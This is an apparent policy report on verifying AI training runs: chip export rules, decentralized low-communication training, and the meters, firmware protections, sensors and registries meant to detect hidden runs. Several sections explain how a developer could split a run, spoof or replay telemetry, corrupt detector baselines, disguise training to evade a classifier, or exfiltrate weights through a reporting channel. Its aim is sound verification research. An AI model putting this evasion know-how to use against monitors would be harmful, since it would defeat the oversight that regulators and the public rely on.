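### What the law adds together

The laws in the EU and California count all of a model's training together, so dividing a run into several jobs doesn't change a developer's legal obligations. But the developer is supposed to add up the parts, and these laws don't require the cloud companies that rent out the chips to compare their records. A dishonest developer can therefore leave out part of a run without any single provider recognizing that it is missing.

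Customer identification has advanced mainly through export controls. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but that directive lapsed with the order in January 2025. A January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026) covers certain advanced chips sold to China and Macau. It requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

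A broader rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop foreign data centers from renting chips to customers who could not lawfully buy them, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Until then, American export controls did not prevent such rentals, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS had taken that position in 2009 and again in 2014.

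According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that were already providing such computing have 90 days to get a license.

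"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format used. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. This unit avoids the problem that number formats caused for the executive order's cluster threshold, because a chip that is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit gets the same score in both.

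This limit is very close to Seferis and Fist's rate threshold of 1,070 H100s. It applies to the total capacity at one data center or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It applies worldwide because the restriction stays with the chips wherever they go, and if the customer is a subsidiary, it considers the ultimate parent company. Suppliers and data center companies now have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers.

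But the rule adds up chips rather than operations and doesn't distinguish training from inference. It covers only customers from a limited group of countries, so it wouldn't apply to an American or European developer who split a run. The definition depends on how sites are connected, so it apparently doesn't combine what one customer rents from separate providers whose sites aren't connected, which is the case that compute structuring exploits. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise.

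## Training across distant sites with little communication

A developer who splits a run in parallel among separate sites has to combine the updates from each site. Conventional training does this at every step, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 Mbit/s, a typical upload speed for consumers, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Low-communication training can reduce the traffic enough for these connections, with some loss of efficiency.

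### Many steps alone, then an average

In the basic method, every site holds a full copy of the model, and the sites repeat a cycle:

1. All M sites start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps and ends with slightly different weights, θ_m.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, θ − θ_m, and sends the result to the other sites or to a central server.
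4. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the weights they started from.

In symbols,

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ − θ_m)

θ_new = θ − α · Δ

If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo, published in 2023, adds momentum, so that each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) reports that this produces a much better model than plain averaging. With DiLoCo, the copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

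The average rate at which a site sends data is

R = N · b / (H · t · c)

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, t the seconds per step, and c the factor by which compression shrinks each exchange.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that shows how much this saves. Contributors trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, and each site took 20 minutes to train for 30 steps, or 40 seconds per step. At four bytes per parameter, a full set of changes takes up 288 GB. Each site would have had to send, on average,

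at every step: 288 GB / 40 s = 7.2 GB/s

every 30 steps: 7.2 GB/s / 30 = 240 MB/s

every 30 steps, with 146-fold compression: 240 MB/s / 146 ≈ 1.6 MB/s

The last figure, which is what the run actually needed, is about 13 Mbit/s.

The compression left out most of the changes. From each block of 4,096, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so each block took 896 bits instead of 131,072. The site added most of what it hadn't sent to its next set of changes, so a small change could still be sent later if it kept growing. The exchanges took about 70 seconds per round, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time training.

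The earlier INTELLECT-1 run synchronized only every 100 steps but used much weaker compression. Its chips spent about 82 percent of their time training, although the model was seven times smaller.

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but still sends each update all at once. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into parts and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Epoch AI reports that this, combined with the use of 4-bit numbers, reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with conventional training. Smaller, more frequent transfers also replace the large bursts that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used to detect DiLoCo.

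### Why more sites make training less efficient

Copies of a model that train separately become less alike, and their average may perform worse than any of them. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error. If two copies descend into parallel valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them.

Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase cost the same, the operations needed to match conventional training would rise by a factor of

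1.5^(log M / log 8)

For 64 sites this is 2.25, and for 10,000 it is about 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. In Rahman's model, too, the number of copies usually matters most. Synchronizing less often reduces effective compute by 2 to 10 percent, and strong compression reduces it by about 1 percent.

Google's results with eight copies are better than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with and without reduced communication, and found no consistent difference on standard tests. In one comparison, scores averaged 64.1 percent with reduced communication and 64.4 percent without. Such tests may be too coarse to reveal a moderate loss of efficiency. The drift also seems to affect larger models less, which would help a frontier developer.

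Eight copies is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that a run on small sites would need. *SPICE* (2026) reports that when bandwidth is scarce, sites do better by exchanging fewer numbers with more partners, and that this limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

### The record so far

The table shows the main runs for which developers have published both the model's size (N) and the number of training tokens (D). The formula 6ND gives the number of operations.

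| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at a time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 contributors in all |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, largest test (April 2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 separate groups of chips |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines |
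| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 GPUs in 5 data centers |

Decoupled DiLoCo is Google's latest version of the method. A central server combines whatever updates have arrived, so a slow or broken group of chips no longer holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Douillard's post about the system, reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which data centers can often get without building new links.

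In ordinary DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. A contributor to Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B take a different approach to avoid this requirement. Pluralis-8B used pipeline parallelism, with each machine holding one of seven stages of the model. Most of the machines were consumer GPUs, and they joined and left throughout the 40-day run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

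Orion-100B had more parameters than any of the others but barely began training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the run as a system test that the developers stopped after about two days because of the cost. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B did.

Covenant-72B is therefore the largest of these runs by number of operations. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison isn't controlled, and better training data may explain part of the result. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

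Training with a large number of operations doesn't guarantee a capable model. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model whose developers reported training it on 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as random guessing among four answers.

### The distance to the frontier

The inspector's 50,000 accelerators could perform all of Covenant-72B's operations in less than seven hours. The run was about half the size that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban, but 48 times the level at which that treaty would require approval and monitoring. The EU's threshold is 21 times the run's total, and Llama 3.1 405B used 79 times as much compute as the run. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, and its range for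 those runs includes Covenant-72B's total.

Decentralized training runs have been catching up with frontier runs in compute. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. That is enough for a training run of GPT-4's generation but not for the frontier of 2025. Bitcoin is a more favorable comparison, because its network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money could pay for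 an AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 in the coming years.

If training compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a run would reach about 10^25 operations around March 2027. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were much smaller runs than Covenant-72B, so they are not evidence that growth is continuing at that rate.

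### Which signals weaken and which remain

Low-communication training makes the size of any single cluster less informative, because many small clusters can work on one model. It also weakens tests based on network speed. Douillard reports simulations in which eight data centers needed 198 Gbit/s for conventional training but only 0.84 Gbit/s with the new low-communication method. The treaty draft automatically counts chips as one set above 25 Gbit/s, a threshold that only the conventional run would exceed.

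Slow links between sites aren't suspicious in themselves, since lawful developers also have reasons to use these methods. Google's main aim was to keep training running when hardware fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, chips split into eight independent groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure.

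Spreading a training run across sites doesn't reduce the total computation, and lower efficiency increases it. Fifty thousand H100s cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices and draw about 50 megawatts, whether they are in one building or a thousand. If Epoch AI's naive formula held for a thousand sites, the run would need almost four times as many operations. The developer would have to buy more chips or run them for longer, and would use more electricity in total.

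But no single meter shows these totals. Each of the thousand sites would draw only about 50 kilowatts, roughly as much as 40 American households. A verifier could still add up chip sales, purchases and payments, or hear from someone who worked on the project. Within each site, the accelerators train their copy of the model in the conventional way, so a sensor on the chips or their power cables might still detect the training, but the verifier would have to know where to put it.

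### Who controls the run

Kryś and colleagues recommend separating what they call distributed training from decentralized training, which writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites, as Google does with its large data centers on fast links. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their hardware without a central coordinator. Both make a run easier to split among cloud accounts and harder to detect, but decentralized training also raises concerns about who gets powerful models and who could stop them.

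Decentralized training lets people without a large data center make their own models. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread across sites than pretraining because they need less communication. INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run when Epoch AI wrote its review, used more than 800 machines to further train a 32-billion-parameter model. However, a later test cited by Kryś and colleagues suggested that the resulting model was worse than the one it started from.

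Kryś and colleagues reported in July 2025 that start-ups working on decentralized training had raised an estimated $145 million and hoped to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was still only comparable to a model from 2023. Kryś and colleagues say that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society develops good defenses. They also see benefits in decentralized training, such as using private data without moving it and preventing a few companies from gaining too much power.

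The other concern is whether anyone could shut down a dangerous model. When a company publishes a model's weights, running the model at large scale still requires specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centers where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network would have no such point of control, and it could reorganize itself whenever a machine dropped out.

No project had trained a model entirely without central services by July 2025, and the big runs of 2026 hadn't either. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates through storage provided by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to use. For Pluralis-8B, a single program decided which machines could join. A government with authority over these services could probably have disrupted either run. Removing individual machines would have had much less effect, since Pluralis-8B kept training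 even though machines left 607 times.

No machine holds the complete weights of Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues present this as a way for contributors to keep the model's value. It could also slow the spread of a dangerous model, but an inspector who seized one machine would have only a fragment to examine.

Ansari warns that if dispersed training continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade. In the most skeptical argument Ansari discusses, Mueller holds that computing for AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think large companies will probably keep their lead, and they expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because large companies can adopt any method that works for small groups and have far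 more chips to use it with.

### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Rahman's simulation suggests that a developer could exceed the training thresholds in current and proposed rules using only clusters too small to require registration, though costs would rise steeply with scale.

This result extrapolates far beyond anything developers have tried. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B supports the estimates for compression and time spent communicating, but it did not test hundreds of copies or a run near the legal thresholds. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to continue for up to two years, during which inspectors or informants might discover the project.

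Even if the exact costs are wrong, a rule based only on large clusters clearly has a gap. Rahman rates six ways of closing it:

| Countermeasure | Effect against non-state groups | Effect against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
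| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two.

A registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It should work particularly well against dispersed training, which needs more chips than a conventional run. Servers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message, because a signal can't travel faster than light. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong. But most existing chips don't support such checks, and a developer could mix older, unregistered chips with newer ones. Ansari also rates a registry as a near-term project, not one that governments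 could deploy today.

The memory limit addresses a weakness in rules that measure only speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster below the speed limit can hold a larger model than its speed would suggest. Rahman proposed a limit like the one now in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Secret training would still be possible under it, but Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more and need around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

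Using more sites also requires more people to install and maintain equipment, and any of them might report the project. Rahman points to a US program that pays financial fraud whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend them to reports of unauthorized training. Such programs need no new hardware, but they are unlikely to reach people working on a secret project for a foreign government.

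Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year on each other's facilities from 2011 to 2022. Evidence at one site could lead inspectors to the others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because training with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after some sites are lost. Investigators can also trace a project's spending, since running hundreds of sites requires buying chips, renting buildings and paying staff.

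Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic much less promising. Encryption hides what the sites send, so a monitor can see only how much data they send and where. The traffic fits within an ordinary broadband connection, and a developer can vary its timing and route without slowing the training much. Limiting everyone's internet speed would hinder such runs, but few governments could impose this on millions of lawful users.

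Sarbakysh and Moskvin did detect an undisguised low-communication run by its traffic, but on a known cluster where they had set a limit of 1 MB/s to suit inference. Each Covenant-72B site sent an average of 1.6 MB/s, which would have exceeded that limit even without counting the updates it received. That is almost 6 GB an hour, nearly three times the level of the monitor's backup alarm. But 1.6 MB/s is less than a quarter of the average upload speed of an American home, which Rahman gives as 57 Mbit/s, so the same traffic would pass unnoticed on the public internet.

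The two findings are therefore compatible. Traffic monitoring can help a verifier who knows where the chips are, can watch every connection and knows how little traffic the permitted work needs. It does little to help find undeclared sites. At a known site, a hard cap on traffic would also slow a run like Covenant-72B. At 1 MB/s, sending one of its compressed updates would take 33 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes of training between exchanges.

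## Who can trust the readings, and what they reveal

A meter at a known site is useful only if its readings are true, and operators will resist it if the readings reveal too much. Governments and technology companies had a similar dispute over encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Few people bought the chip, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could bypass the escrow and still encrypt their calls.

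Officials later asked for similar access to phones and messaging services. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) objected that access built for the authorities is a weakness that others can use. Such access makes a system more complex, and therefore more likely to contain flaws, and whoever stores the keys becomes a target. In Greece, unknown attackers had misused the police wiretapping function in a telephone network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. Some later designs tried to avoid a single keyholder. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) lets other devices in the scheme, rather than one central authority, approve an unlocking request.

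Monitoring in AI chips raises similar concerns. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use it to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that companies may worry about exposing their trade secrets.

### How far the objection applies to a meter

A coarse meter can count the bytes on an encrypted link without holding a key to anyone's data. A network tap is closer to key escrow. It copies some of the traffic so that a verifier can check it against the declared work, and Baker and colleagues note that this is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the decryption key. A protected meter does need a key to sign its readings, but someone who stole that key could only forge readings, not decrypt the operator's files.

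The software around the meter might be able to read content, even though the meter itself doesn't. Readings from inside a chip pass through firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. An attacker who got into that firmware through the monitoring function might gain access to much more than the counters.

A thief could also use the reporting channel to steal model weights. If each of the inspector's 50,000 accelerators sends nine four-byte readings a second, the channel has to carry 1.8 MB/s. At that rate, a thief who took it over could send out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which total 810 GB, in a little over five days. If the channel carried only one bit per accelerator per hour, for "alarm" or "no alarm", the same theft would take almost 15,000 years.

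A central archive of readings from every large AI company would also be a tempting target for thieves, as a store of escrowed keys is. A thief would learn about the companies' activities but not get their data, so a coarse meter avoids the worst weakness of key escrow. Its designers still have to limit what its software can access, how much it can send and who keeps the results.

Nvidia already runs a reporting channel, though its aim is to prevent chip diversion, not to detect training. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification, to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries. Nvidia presents its expanded compliance program as oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed. Once operators have installed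 such a channel, adding other readings to it would presumably be easier than building a new one, so the rules on its use matter from the start.

### Readings from the operator's own software

The cheapest meter is a program on the operator's machines, but it is also the easiest to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their interconnect prototype "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls both the measurement and the report. They think an average developer could hide violations without much effort. They suggest using the prototype as a voluntary confidence-building measure within one country, and say it needs more secure hardware before anyone relies on it.

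Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. A better detector wouldn't help, because it would correctly classify the job in the readings, which isn't the one running on the chip.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that doesn't depend on honest counters. They observe that even an H100 has no sealed log, and that the computer controlling it, the host, can reset, forge or suppress its counters. In their method, the verifier sends puzzles to the chip and times the answers. They tested four kinds:

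- **Hash search:** the chip tries random inputs until one gives a hash below a target value. If each try succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p tries on average.
- **Sequential squaring:** the chip squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.
- **Matrix multiplication:** the chip multiplies two random matrices, using the same circuits that do most of the work in AI.
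- **Memory test:** the chip stores a block of random data and, at unpredictable times, has to compute a hash that requires reading it.

The verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the work. If the chip returns C as the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector v and tests whether

A · (B · v) = C · v

For n-by-n matrices, this takes about n² steps instead of n³. Each test misses a wrong answer at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues use five tests, so the chance that all of them miss it is at most 1 in 32.

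The memory test works because a chip reads its own memory much faster than the host's. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 GB/s, while its connection to the host carries about 64 GB/s. Reading 40 GB therefore takes about 0.01 seconds from the chip's memory and about 0.6 seconds from the host's. An operator who had moved the random data off the chip to make room for a model would answer late.

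On a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, hash puzzles took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a larger model caused a longer delay. The delay shows that the chip was busy, but not whether it was training. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The tests seem best suited to confirming that chips declared idle are idle. They also use electricity and computing time. The researchers accept that the method is limited because an operator could pass the puzzle to another chip of the same type. The verifier would therefore need to know about all of the operator's chips.

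### Readings from protected firmware

Another approach is to protect the chip's existing counters. Rahman and Tajdari say that their detector needs three protections before a verifier can use it against an operator:

1. **A tamper-resistant read path:** the monitoring program gets its values from a source that the operator can't alter. Otherwise, the chip could put a valid signature on false numbers.
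2. **An authenticated channel:** the chip signs each report with a key built into the hardware. The report also includes a fresh random number, so the operator can't resend an old one.
3. **Secure boot:** the chip checks at start-up that the monitoring program and the detector are the approved versions. Otherwise, the operator could install a detector that labels everything as inference.

Kimpson and colleagues say that tamper-resistant read paths and trustworthy monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Flaws in related technology give some reason for caution. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. Monfared and colleagues report that Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as outside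 the scope of the H100's protected mode. However, an operator who owns the building has unlimited time for such attacks.

A flaw in the hardware itself is usually permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The verifier may also suspect a chip maker in the operator's country of helping to falsify the readings, while the operator may suspect that chips made by a company in the verifier's country contain a hidden means of spying.

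Ansari compares two designs for new chips. One spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits over the chip. They would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors, and an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but each is physically exposed. The other puts a single processor inside a protected enclosure, which is easier to defend, but all the security depends on that processor. Ansari argues that neither design has to be unbreakable. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find, as with the seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

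### Readings from a cloud provider

A customer can't easily change a cloud provider's records, but the provider can. Ansari notes that the rules in Executive Order 14110 showed that such reporting is practical, but nobody has tested whether it stays accurate and complete when a provider wants to mislead. The records also don't cover private data centers or whatever the customer runs elsewhere.

Auditors could compare the provider's usage logs with its invoices, electricity bills and chip purchases. Baker and colleagues regard financial audits as a useful supplement because forging documents is harder when employees can report it. A provider hiding a large run for a customer would have to make several sets of records agree. This check is weaker when the provider trains its own models, because no outside customer has a matching invoice.

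### Readings from a sensor outside the machines

Measurements from an external sensor don't pass through the operator's chips or software, but the operator could still interfere with the sensor or route electricity around it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe on the power supply would need tamper-resistant parts and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authorities. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and could check the power readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

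A sensor's location determines what it can miss. Kimpson's probe measured current in the cable to the GPU but not the current the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data center. Measuring each chip separately gives smaller errors but may require changes to every server, and covering all the world's data center chips this way would take millions of sensors.

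Even with a perfect sensor, an operator can fool a detector by secretly training during the recordings used to establish what permitted work looks like. In one of Kimpson's tests, a disguised run was completely hidden when about 5 percent of the samples used to set the alarm level came from training. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings. Kimpson compares them to the templates used in nuclear warhead inspections. Inspectors check a warhead against a recorded template, and the hard part is showing that the template came from a real warhead.

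The operator also needs reasons to trust the sensor, which could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides have examined. The operator could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and keep the rest disconnected from the internet. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the operator watched, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

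| Source of the readings | Who could falsify them | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | The operator, with little effort | Protection against invented or replayed readings |
| Protected firmware | The chip's maker, or an operator who breaks its security | The three protections, and tests against a well-funded attacker |
| Cloud provider | The provider | Independent checks, and records of private data centers |
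| External sensor | An operator who reaches the sensor, bypasses it or corrupts its reference recordings | Sensors that both sides have vetted, and secure installation at scale |

### The place of sensors among six layers

Baker and colleagues don't expect any one source of evidence to be beyond doubt. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

1. Security features inside AI chips
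2. Network taps
3. Power meters and other analog sensors
4. Whistleblower programs
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once complete, to be able to verify compliance on its own. A power meter is only one part of the third layer. The verifier also has to rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers, then check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing at the site. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement because it gives too little detail to establish what kind of model an operator trained or used. That judgment seems too strict for an agreement that bans all large training runs, but right for one that allows some and forbids others.

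The layers that depend on people also help protect the sensors. Altering a chip design or installing a hidden cable usually requires several people, and any of them might report it. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and such lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

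### What power and traffic records disclose

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they include no weights, training data or code. But readings without content can still contain business secrets. Suppose a traffic meter shows that each copy of a model sends 810 GB per exchange, and another meter shows that the run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the exchange uses two bytes per weight, then

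N ≈ 810 × 10^9 / 2 = 405 billion parameters

D ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 15.6 trillion tokens

These are the size and amount of training data of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published both, but many developers keep theirs secret. The estimate would be rougher for a mixture-of-experts model, which doesn't use all its weights for every token.

Inference traffic indicates customer demand. A text service that sends 85 kB/s handles about 40,000 tokens a second, so a competitor who knew its prices could estimate its revenue. Several months of records could also show when a company started a long training run, whether it stopped early, and how much capacity it moved to customers before a product launch. Investors and rivals would value this information.

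Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic totals could reveal something about the models in use. They consider this easy to address and suggest encrypting the traffic, but encryption hides the contents of a message and leaves the number of bytes visible. Limiting who can see the totals would help more.

Much more detailed signals can reveal a model's design. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Kimpson and colleagues mention similar results from traffic between a chip and its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks that recovered a model's weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from which experts a mixture-of-experts model selected. Their own training detector uses a probe around a GPU's power cables, so a verifier with that equipment might learn far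 more than whether the chip is training. These results don't imply that an electricity bill discloses a model's design.

### Choosing how much to record

More frequent and more local readings generally make detection easier, but they also disclose more.

| Reading | What it helps to establish | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A site's electricity use each month | A rough limit on total computation | The growth of the business |
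| A site's power, twice a second | Whether a large training run is producing a regular rhythm | When runs start and stop, and when customers are most active |
| Power, memory use and other counters on each chip, once a second | Whether individual chips are training | Approximate model size and how efficiently the operator uses its chips |
| A chip's current, thousands of times a second | Whether brief weight updates are hidden among inference | Possibly the structure of the model |

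Faster recording can stop helping the verifier while still increasing the risk to the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well at a small fraction of its full recording speed, so a slower recorder would be the better choice unless detecting some disguised training runs required the faster one. They measured how recording speed affected detection but not privacy, so the slower signal might still disclose more than an operator would accept.

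The verifier can also leave detailed readings inside the data center. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. The processor could check locally whether the operator complied with a rule, such as a limit on total training compute, and report only the result. It could also enforce rules, and the power to set them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Requiring several states to agree would make it harder for one government to misuse that power.

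If a device reports only alarms and deletes its readings, the verifier has little to examine afterward and can't apply better detectors developed later. One compromise is to store the readings on site and give the verifier only a hash of them. If an alarm went off, the operator would open the relevant records under supervision, and the verifier would use the hash to check whether anyone had changed them. Old records could still be stolen, so the parties would need to agree on when to delete them.

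Local processing also puts the detector within the operator's reach. When Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version, the most successful evaded it up to 94 percent of the time. They compare that test to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector, but theft would be much easier with a copy in every data center. Both sides could inspect the device's circuits while the verifier kept the detector's settings secret, and the operator could limit the output to a single bit. The device's enclosure would then have to keep the operator out, even though the device would be in the operator's building.
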